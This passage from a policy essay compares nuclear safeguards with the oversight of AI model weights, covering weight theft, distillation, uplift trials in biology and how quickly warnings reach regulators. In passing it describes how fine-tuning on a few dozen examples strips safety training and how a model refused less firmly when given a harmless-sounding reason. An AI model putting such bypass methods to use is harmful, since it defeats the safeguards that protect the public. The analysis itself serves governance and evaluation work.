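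Inspectors would have to check 90 per cent of the devices, compared with 44 per cent of the plutonium cans and 0.23 per cent of the chips in the earlier examples. The formula is exact for a single item but is normally an approximation, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that it overestimates the required sample size by at most three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

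| Devices holding a copy, out of 10,000 | Devices to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 2,057 |
| 100 | 228 |

The search becomes easier as the copies multiply, so inspectors would be most likely to find the model after it had spread.

Even 9,000 is optimistic, because the thief could keep the drive anywhere in the world and no one has a list of all the places to sample from. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise the file when they see it, but an encrypted copy of the weights looks like random data. If inspectors recognised such a file half the time, checking every device would still give them only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

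If inspectors recover a drive holding a stolen copy of a model, they still don't know whether the thief made another copy, whereas 8 kilograms of missing plutonium are accounted for once inspectors recover them.

### Ability that rises after the test

Nuclear accounts record a change of category when an operator enriches natural uranium, which makes it more dangerous, or blends enriched uranium back down. Either process requires a plant that inspectors can watch, whereas an AI model can move up a category on a computer that nobody is watching.

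Someone can make an existing model more capable by training it further on specialised data or by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or scientific software. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which the company treated as High capability, had tools of this kind. Someone can also combine models, for example by letting a general model operate a biological one that it could not replace.

Removing a model's refusals takes even less effort. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke down the safety training of two models by fine-tuning them on as few as ten examples. One was Llama-2, whose weights Meta had released. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own customer service for less than $0.20. Those models are now old, but Gomes also cites a 2025 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that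 a few dozen examples and a few minutes can still be enough to remove safeguards. Such fine-tuning need not teach a model anything new to give users access to abilities that an evaluator might have missed by testing only the model with its safeguards in place.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and giving it the best tools available, as developers already do in some tests. But evaluators can't test it with tools that don't exist yet.

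Seals don't solve the problem either. When the seal on a can of plutonium is intact, an inspector knows that the contents are the same and no more useful for a weapon than before. The nearest equivalent for a model is a hash, the digital fingerprint that Shavit's scheme uses. A matching hash shows that the weights are the ones evaluators tested, but someone may have made the model more capable by connecting it to new tools, without changing the weights. A detection goal would therefore have to cover the model together with its tools and type of access, and evaluators would have to test again whenever any of these changed.

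### How nuclear safeguards treated knowledge

Nuclear safeguards did not depend on tracking knowledge. INFCIRC/153 applies them to "source or special fissionable material", which does not include bomb designs. Secrecy had already failed before the IAEA existed. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union had to build its own plutonium plants before it could test a bomb in 1949.

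That bottleneck is still the main reason inspectors can do without an inventory of knowledge. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories and are difficult to observe. But enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, so monitoring has long concentrated on the material.

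Under the Additional Protocol, states report on research, but this produces a list of projects rather than a balance that can be checked for discrepancies. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain what a state should report about work that uses no nuclear material, such as developing centrifuges for enrichment. The agency asks only for a "general description". The state gives each project's title, location, objectives and progress, and updates the list every year.

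The protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research", so somebody has to decide what counts as basic. The guidelines suggest asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. Extending the rules to knowledge therefore made purpose relevant again. A study of chemical reaction rates is reportable if it is meant to improve reprocessing, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope is not.

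One attempt came closer to tracking knowledge across a border. In 1975 West Germany and Brazil agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, and the following year both signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976) required the supplying government to notify the agency when it transferred "relevant technical information" about designing, building or running nuclear plants. The agency kept inventories of the material, plants and equipment in each country, and a separate list describing the information each had received.

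Under the agreement, the parties would presume that a plant came from the transferred knowledge if the receiving country built it within 20 years and it used essentially the same physical or chemical process. Safeguards would then apply, so no one had to trace what engineers did with the information. The recipient could pass the information to a third country only if the IAEA had arranged safeguards for its use there. The parties suspended these safeguards under a protocol of October 1998.

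The 1976 rule is probably the most useful nuclear precedent for model weights. A similar rule for AI could presume that a model closely resembling a stolen or licensed one was derived from it, unless its owner showed otherwise. But the 1976 rule relied on plants that inspectors could visit, whereas a copied model may run on a computer in someone's home. The agreement also excluded technical information that was already public, and the same exclusion for AI would cover any weights a developer has published.

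### Skills that text does not carry

Some scholars think that the most important knowledge for making weapons can't be copied into a file. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so it can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means", such as computer files, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. People learn it by doing the work or from someone who has done it.

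Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections, MacKenzie and Spinardi write in a summary for The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls tacit knowledge the "less apparent component" of a weapons programme, alongside material, plants and money.

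MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later programme would have to reinvent them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that losing tacit knowledge would help make disarmament hard to reverse. Model weights differ in this respect too, because a file left unused for thirty years loses nothing if the disk survives.

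Two studies reach similar conclusions about biology. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares past weapons programmes and finds that attempts to transfer a process from one site to another often failed unless experienced staff went along with the written instructions. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises analysts who infer from published research that a weapon would be easy to make, because they tend to overlook the craft skill and organisation behind a successful experiment.

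These studies show that the need to acquire tacit skills slows a weapons programme but does not necessarily stop it, since several states have managed to reinvent the skills they lacked. The evidence also comes from before people could describe a failed experiment to an AI model and ask what had gone wrong. Experienced supervisors pass on tacit knowledge partly by answering such questions, and a model might be able to answer some of them even though its training data contain no complete account of the skill.

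Allison and Herzog expect AI to lower the barrier in this way. They think language models may guide less experienced staff through work that used to require experts, though they acknowledge the models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. They cite the opposing view of Alexander Montgomery, who argued in 2025 that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that states probably already have people who can use it.

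Allison and Herzog's article does not measure any of this. It models a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others detect one. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50 on an abstract scale, values chosen to represent detection's current advantage. They present the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast. It can show what would follow if AI eroded the skill barrier quickly, but not whether AI is doing so.

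Anthropic's crop-defence exercise is more direct evidence, because Mythos 5.1 may have given the generalists some of what specialists know about planning. But the teams produced documents, which can hold only explicit knowledge. Nobody had to make a plan work in a laboratory, where the tacit knowledge that Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley describe would matter most.

The dispute therefore affects the kind of risk as well as its size. As long as hands-on skill is the bottleneck, a stolen or published model is like a leaked bomb design, dangerous mainly in the hands of the few who can use it. If models learn to supply that skill, knowledge that once had to spread through people could be copied as a file, removing the one bottleneck that, like plutonium, had been hard to reproduce.

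### Closed weights and released weights

While a developer keeps its weights closed, it can guard them much as an operator guards a plutonium store, by holding them on a few machines, limiting who has access, and monitoring what leaves. If outgoing traffic is capped at one megabit a second, sending out the 200-gigabyte file would take 18 and a half days, which would give security staff time to notice. An employee could avoid the cap by copying the file to a portable drive, so the machines need physical protection too.

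A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can also see how people use the model, because every question passes through the developer's computers. It can log the exchanges, look for signs of misuse and cut off customers. Nuclear inspectors have nothing so detailed, because their cameras cannot show what a government intends to do with its plutonium. But the logs belong to the developer, so an outside inspector would need the right to examine them and a way to confirm that they were complete.

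Seals and cameras have a workable counterpart for closed models, but material accountancy does not. This matters because accountancy gives inspectors a second check when a seal is broken: they can measure the plutonium to see whether any is missing. After a break-in at a data centre, an inspector who finds every copy of a model in place still can't tell whether the intruder made another. Guarding a model therefore has to work every time, since no later count can make up for a failure.

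A rival can reproduce some of a model's ability without its weights by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, because the developer sends answers to customers as part of its ordinary business. The developer can watch for customers who ask unusually large numbers of questions, though a patient rival could spread its questions over many accounts.

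Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer guard them or log their use. According to Gomes, the online platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people could run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers, where cloud monitoring can't reach them. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which is one argument for counting chips. But the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware requirements limit access to the newest abilities for a while, but they do much less to limit access to any fixed level of ability, such as the level needed to help a novice.

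Gomes does not conclude that governments should ban releases, arguing that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unrecorded use, which leaves authorities with less to inspect. Many countries also depend on released weights for AI that they control, because they could not train a leading model themselves. Gomes would instead build checks into chips, which would record training runs and limit the computation available to unverified work. These checks would make some uses of a released model visible again, but only on new chips, and Gomes acknowledges that the older chips already in use are a problem. The checks also would not show how many copies of a model exist.

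Inspectors would have to treat released models as nuclear safeguards treated bomb designs. They would assume that the knowledge is already available and monitor what a weapon-maker still needs, such as equipment, materials and trained people. This worked for nuclear weapons because plutonium stayed scarce after the designs had spread. Some chemical precursors offer a similar bottleneck, but living organisms offer a much weaker one because they can multiply from a sample too small for anyone to notice it missing.

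## Whether AI uplift can be measured precisely enough

Nobody can count the copies of a model that has spread or measure a user's skill, so a capability threshold has to depend on uplift. A detection goal is usable only if the measurement error is small relative to the goal. For plutonium, this means keeping the standard error below about 2.4 kilograms. A few trials have now published uplift figures with error ranges, so the error can be compared with a proposed AI threshold in the same way.

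### Four kinds of evidence

| Method | What evaluators observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model's answers to set questions | The user, and any practical work |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' opinions after trying to get dangerous help from the model | A comparison group, and the errors a novice wouldn't notice |
| Planning trial | Written work by people with and without the model | Hands-on skill, materials and persistence |
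| Laboratory trial | Practical work by people with and without the model | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps |

Knowledge tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but many are now too easy for the leading models. On a virology test from the research group SecureBio, experts average 22.1 per cent. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent in February 2026. A score twice as high as an expert's doesn't mean that a novice with the model will succeed twice as often.

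Anthropic uses most of these tests only to rule an ability out. A low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a high score leaves the question open. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic called its automated tests for the higher of its two biological thresholds "largely saturated" and relied mainly on people. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already asked whether developers' tests track the real danger.

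Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that no test writer anticipated. More than a dozen specialists examined Opus 4.6 and found it useful for summarising research quickly, but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. Their opinion is helpful, but it has no error range. A specialist may also dismiss a bad suggestion that a novice would spend weeks following.

Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to several leading models from 2025 raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The headline figure of 4.16 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy rose about 3.4 times, so the size of the reported uplift depends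 on which measure is used.

The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start, and the group with models scored 53 per cent against 58 per cent for the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need for a literature search, which models speed up. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set, so the comparison is weak.

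### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but not AI tools. The second, of 77, could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

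Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used an AI model.

The researchers registered completion of all three core tasks in advance as the main outcome. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

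The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial results were more favourable to the models. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner, which was statistically significant. Across the four main tasks, the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 recorded steps. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than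 any single model, which fits the argument that people learn tacit skills partly by watching someone else.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimate that models multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5 per cent. An analysis chosen after a disappointing main result deserves less trust than a registered one, but nine successes in total were too few for a precise estimate.

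### The smallest uplift the trial could detect

The 3.3-standard-error rule for plutonium also works for uplift if the ratios are converted to logarithms, which puts a halving and a doubling equally far from no effect. The calculation below is a rough one that Hong and colleagues do not make themselves. It treats their pooled interval as a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, where a 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide:

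σ = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.32

smallest detectable uplift = e^(3.29 × 0.32) ≈ 2.9

At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a trial this precise has a 95 per cent chance of detecting uplift only if the model multiplies novices' success by about 2.9 or more. The alarm threshold would be a measured ratio of about 1.7, which is above the 1.42 that the researchers found.

| True uplift | Chance that the alarm sounds |
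|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1.42 times | 29% |
| 2 times | 69% |
| 2.9 times | 95% |

Applying the same method to the registered main outcome gives a smallest detectable uplift of about seven times.

Measurement error matters just as much to a body that acts when it "cannot exclude" a dangerous level of help. The pooled result makes an average uplift above 2.62 unlikely but leaves anything below that possible. If the threshold were a doubling, the body would have to treat the mid-2025 models as over it, even though the best estimate is 1.4. A more precise trial with the same estimate could have shown that they were below it. Under this rule, imprecision therefore leads to unnecessary restrictions rather than the missed dangers it causes under the other rule.

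### Anthropic's numerical cut-offs

In 2025 Anthropic set numerical cut-offs for some of the trials that informed its decisions. All three trials in the table tested written plans. A critical failure is a single mistake that would probably make the plan unworkable.

| System card | People tested | Cut-off | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Contractors, in groups of 8–10 | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
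| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts | Warning above 2 times, or below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97 times; 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | PhD-level experts | Warning below 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 failures |

In the first trial, the control group's plans scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group's scored 63 per cent. The result was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which was sensible given how small the trial was. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. Even on the generous assumption that this is the spread among individuals, nine people in each group would give a 95 per cent interval for the uplift of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, with the cut-off of 2.8 well inside it.

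The upper cut-off of five times had a different problem, because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score of 100 per cent would have been an uplift of only four times.

The Opus 4.5 result was even closer to its cut-off. Anthropic's figures imply that the control group averaged about 33.9 per cent. If that average had been half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have reached two times. Participants had four days, twice as long as in the earlier Opus 4 trial, where the control group averaged about 27 per cent by the same arithmetic. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but a change of a few points in the control group's average can affect the measured uplift as much as the model does. Anthropic had warned that the cut-offs were highly conservative and that written plans might be a poor guide to practical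 results.

By the next card, Anthropic had dropped the multiple for this trial and lowered the failure cut-off from 4.5 to 1.8, saying the new figure better represented the obstacles to turning a plan into practical work. This did not change the verdict on Opus 4.6, which was above both figures. But Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on that model's card. That result would have counted as a warning under the old cut-off but did not under the new one.

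The trials also failed to rank the models consistently, which in a nuclear inspection would be a reason to check the instruments. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model at the time, yet people using it made more critical failures than people using Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, which may explain the difference.

Later cards rely more on overall judgement, and yes-or-no cut-offs carry less weight under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable existing model. It described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons as "limited" and acknowledged uncertainty. These judgements may be sounder than a verdict based on half a percentage point, but outsiders can't calculate how likely they are to be wrong.

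Comparing companies is even harder. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one human uplift trial at Anthropic and none at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Why a kilogram is easier to measure

Two careful evaluators can find different uplifts for the same AI model without either making a mistake, if they test different people on different tasks. This differs from weighing nuclear material, where inspectors' scales can be wrong but there is one correct mass to find.

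The choice of task limits how large a multiple the uplift can be. In the cell-growing task, 55.3 per cent of people succeeded without a model, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the uplift would have been only 1.8 times. On a task that 5 per cent can do unaided, the limit is 20 times. A developer that wanted a low multiple could therefore choose an easy task. Also reporting the gain in percentage points would help, though the success rate without a model limits that gain too.

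Scores on written plans are also hard to interpret. In a second trial with Opus 4.6, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. If every plan would fail in practice, doubling the average score may not increase the number of successes.

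The baseline also changes. Anthropic's cards define success relative to the tools of 2023, but a control group recruited in 2026 has that year's internet. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and four people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Measuring what people can do without AI will probably become harder as search engines and websites include more AI-written answers.

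The largest uncertainty may be how much of a model's ability people manage to use. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 25 per cent, while the best model working alone scored 49 per cent, so the novices often didn't get or use the better answers available to them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model to spot a problem. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone may not improve results.

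An average over ordinary volunteers is a poor measure of what a skilled and persistent user could achieve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer models and specialised tools could change it. Nuclear safeguards officials don't have to account for a user's skill in this way, because the amount of plutonium in a container is the same whoever steals it.

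### Whether an imprecise goal is still useful

Supporters of a numerical threshold can reply that the IAEA kept its significant quantity (SQ) even though accountancy could not meet the goal at plants like Rokkasho, where Miller put the smallest detectable loss at more than 30 SQs. The laboratory trial was much closer to the precision it needed. Its standard error would have to fall by about a third to detect a doubling of novices' success, while the error at Rokkasho was about 30 times too large.

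An AI goal can be worth setting even if today's trials can't meet it. A body could set the goal of detecting a twofold uplift, publish the fact that current laboratory trials reliably detect only about a threefold one, and use the gap to argue for more research money. It could also follow Anthropic's example with Opus 4 and require precautions somewhat below the cut-off, with a margin proportional to the error. Even a small trial would clearly show a tenfold uplift.

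However, this comparison makes AI measurement look more precise than it is. The error at Rokkasho came from instruments whose performance engineers had studied for years, and inspectors had seals and cameras as a backup. The interval from the laboratory trial covers chance differences among participants and some variation among tasks, but not the effects of better-trained users, newer models or a real weapon-maker's motivation. The true error is therefore larger than 0.32, by an unknown amount. AI evaluators also have no easy case comparable to the nuclear inspectors' sealed cans.

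Larger trials would reduce the error due to chance. If all of the error shrank with the square root of the number of participants, a trial like Hong's would need about 360 people to detect a doubling of success and about 1,050 to detect a 50 per cent increase. These figures are optimistic, because the pooled estimate also depends on how much uplift varies between tasks, and recruiting more people for the same five tasks wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. A trial that used only the original main outcome would need around 900 people to detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent. They could spend up to 156 hours each in the laboratory, or about 140,000 hours in total.

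Trials would need fewer participants if they used tasks of middling difficulty. If 40 per cent of people could complete a task without a model, fewer than 300 participants would be enough to detect a rise to 60 per cent with one. Recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, also gives more information about people who never finish. But tasks of middling difficulty may not include the steps that actually stop a weapon-maker.

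A shared protocol could reduce some of the errors that larger trials can't. Developers could agree on the same tasks, time limits, participant training and grading rules, and register the cut-off before each trial. Together, five independent trials as precise as Hong's could detect an uplift of about 1.6 times. Each trial could also include a third group using an old model whose weights and tools never change. If that group's results rose from one year to the next, evaluators would know that the participants or conditions had changed.

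Some groundwork for a protocol exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI developers, shares SecureBio's virology test among its members and helped pay for the laboratory trial. Anthropic had an older model's results regraded when the scoring rules for its planning trial changed, a small step towards a common scale. But a protocol would still have to specify whose uplift counts. An average uplift of 1.4 times could mean that a model helps everyone a little, or that it helps a few people enormously and most not at all. An inspector looking for weapons would be more concerned about those few.

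## Whether a warning would come in time and reach someone able to act

However precisely evaluators measure uplift, the result is useful only if somebody receives it while there is still time to act. Nuclear inspectors face the same constraint. They need time to notice that a significant quantity (SQ) is missing, and governments need time to respond. A warning is timely only if both fit into the time the state needs to finish its weapon:

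time to detect + time to respond < time to finish

### Cochran's case against the one-month goal

Thomas Cochran, who had argued for much smaller SQs, criticised the IAEA's timeliness goals in a 2005 paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. He accepted the agency's estimate that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts in 7–10 days. He calculated from wartime shipping dates that the United States had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the agency still gave itself a month to detect that metal was missing. He added that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

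Suppose inspectors check a store of metal every 30 days, and a state needs 10 days to make the metal into weapon parts. If the state took the metal at a random moment, there would be about a one in three chance of a check before it finished. But a state can choose when to act, and if it took the metal the day after the inspectors left, it would finish almost three weeks before they returned.

More frequent checks would solve only part of the problem. Cochran thought even the month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council. If the response takes longer than ten days, the warning is late even when inspectors notice the theft at once. He therefore wanted to stop states without nuclear weapons from holding an SQ of such material at all, and from running enrichment plants or reprocessing spent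 fuel on any scale. That is hard to reconcile with the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the NPT, and several of these states still run enrichment plants. But his reasoning that the only effective control is over who gets an item when no warning can be timely also applies outside the nuclear field.

The usual reply comes from paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, under which safeguards are also meant to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Inspectors don't have to arrive in time to stop a weapon if leaders expect to be caught and punished, since even a discovery on day 30 can leave a government worse off than if it had never tried.

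Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, objects that detection alone deters nobody. A state that expects to ignore, delay or withstand the penalty has little to fear from being found out. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all pursued illicit nuclear work while the IAEA apparently met its formal timeliness goals, and the agency itself uncovered the violation only in North Korea. These cases show that the IAEA can meet its timeliness goals without giving any warning. We can't tell from them how often deterrence worked, because a state that never started a programme wouldn't appear among them.

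Deterrence is a weaker justification for a timeliness goal in AI. Testing a model shows what it can do but doesn't identify the people who will misuse it, so they have no reason to fear the test. An AI warning therefore has to arrive in time for someone to act on it, whereas a late nuclear warning may still have some value.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute at least sets out who must receive a nuclear warning. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports it to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can then impose sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

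The Board has a good deal of discretion before a case reaches the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea revealed that its scientists had enriched uranium in undeclared experiments as recently as 2000. The Board noted "serious concern" but did not report the country to the Security Council. Roberts explains that the agency must report non-compliance, but governments can disagree about what is serious enough to count as non-compliance. South Korea had come forward itself while bringing its Additional Protocol into force, and punishing it might have discouraged others from doing the same.

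Discretion also causes delay. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council a little over four months later. It found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025 but did not report it until September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Rost also points out that the NPT lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. That notice period is much longer than the conversion time for metal.

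Roberts wants governments to agree on penalties before any particular country is accused, because penalties invented during a crisis look unfair and take time to negotiate. This would shorten the response time in the inequality above without requiring more of the inspectors.

### One model's timeline

AI has no agreed equivalent of conversion time, but a closed model passes through a similar series of steps. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, an outside group, SecureBio (2026), had access to two pre-release versions for a week and tested the model's biological abilities. The release date comes from Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress.

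| Step | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Training ends | Near-final versions existed by 2 April 2026 |
| Outsiders run tests | 2–9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off |
| Someone judges whether the model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI, under its own framework |
| The developer applies protections | SecureBio did not systematically test whether determined users could get round them |
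| The developer releases the model | 23 April |
| Open models catch up | Late August, if they trailed by the average four months |

GPT-5.5 scored above the human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Three of the group's biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found that the model usually steered dangerous requests towards general advice, though it sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding reason. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern. This was a kind of warning, and anyone who received it on 9 April had two weeks to act before the release.

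Evaluators sometimes test a model's safeguards only after its release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the abilities of OpenAI's next flagship model before a limited release on 26 June, but its safeguards only afterwards. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90 per cent. OpenAI still had time to improve the safeguards before more people could use the model, because it had released it only to a small set of trusted organisations. If the release had been public, the result would have come too late to improve the safeguards before the first users had access.

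### Four months as a rough limit

A developer can restrict its own model indefinitely, but the restriction is much less useful once anyone can download an equally capable model. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough upper bound on how long a warning about a closed model stays useful.

Epoch AI puts this lag at four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The test is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they come out ahead in just 5 per cent of resampled datasets. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

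Other estimates are both shorter and longer. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and thinks it may arise because open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If the full correction applied, the four-month estimate would rise to nearly eight months.

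Some lags are also shorter than the average. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI scores it at 143.4. Six days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of an updated model that scored 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error. On 25 July, nine weeks after the Opus 4 release, Alibaba released an open model that scored 145.8. A planner as cautious as SAGSI was about conversion times would allow for nine weeks or less.

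None of these figures measures ability in biology. An open model that matches Opus 4 on mathematics and coding could be better or worse at virology. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has used its own tasks to measure the open-model gap for cyberattacks, and an international body would need the same kind of measurement for biological and chemical work. For some specialised tools there is no lag. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes RFdiffusion3, a protein-design system that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025. There was no earlier closed version to test, so nobody could have had this kind of warning.

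The lag also leaves out several things that could make the useful period longer or shorter:

- A group that downloads a model still needs time, skill and materials to do harm.
- A thief could take the weights before release. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
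- Developers sometimes keep their best models private, so the true gap may be wider than the public one.
- Models of similar ability can differ greatly in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 open and closed models and found that their refusal rates for risky biology prompts varied by more than 90 percentage points.

### Why public weights stop the clock for good

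The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a state can act on a closed model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

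The case is a poor example of how to reach such a decision. The dispute seems to have been about whether users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad method for doing so. No international body took part, although the order was aimed at people in every other country. Still, the case shows that a warning about a closed model can be useful after release, because the developer can withdraw the model, fix it and release it again.

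A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. It can delete the download page, but every copy already made will still work. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, thinks safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse. If someone found a new way to get dangerous help from the model a year after release, evaluators could describe the problem exactly, but nobody could recall the model. To be useful, a warning about the model itself must therefore come before its weights become public.

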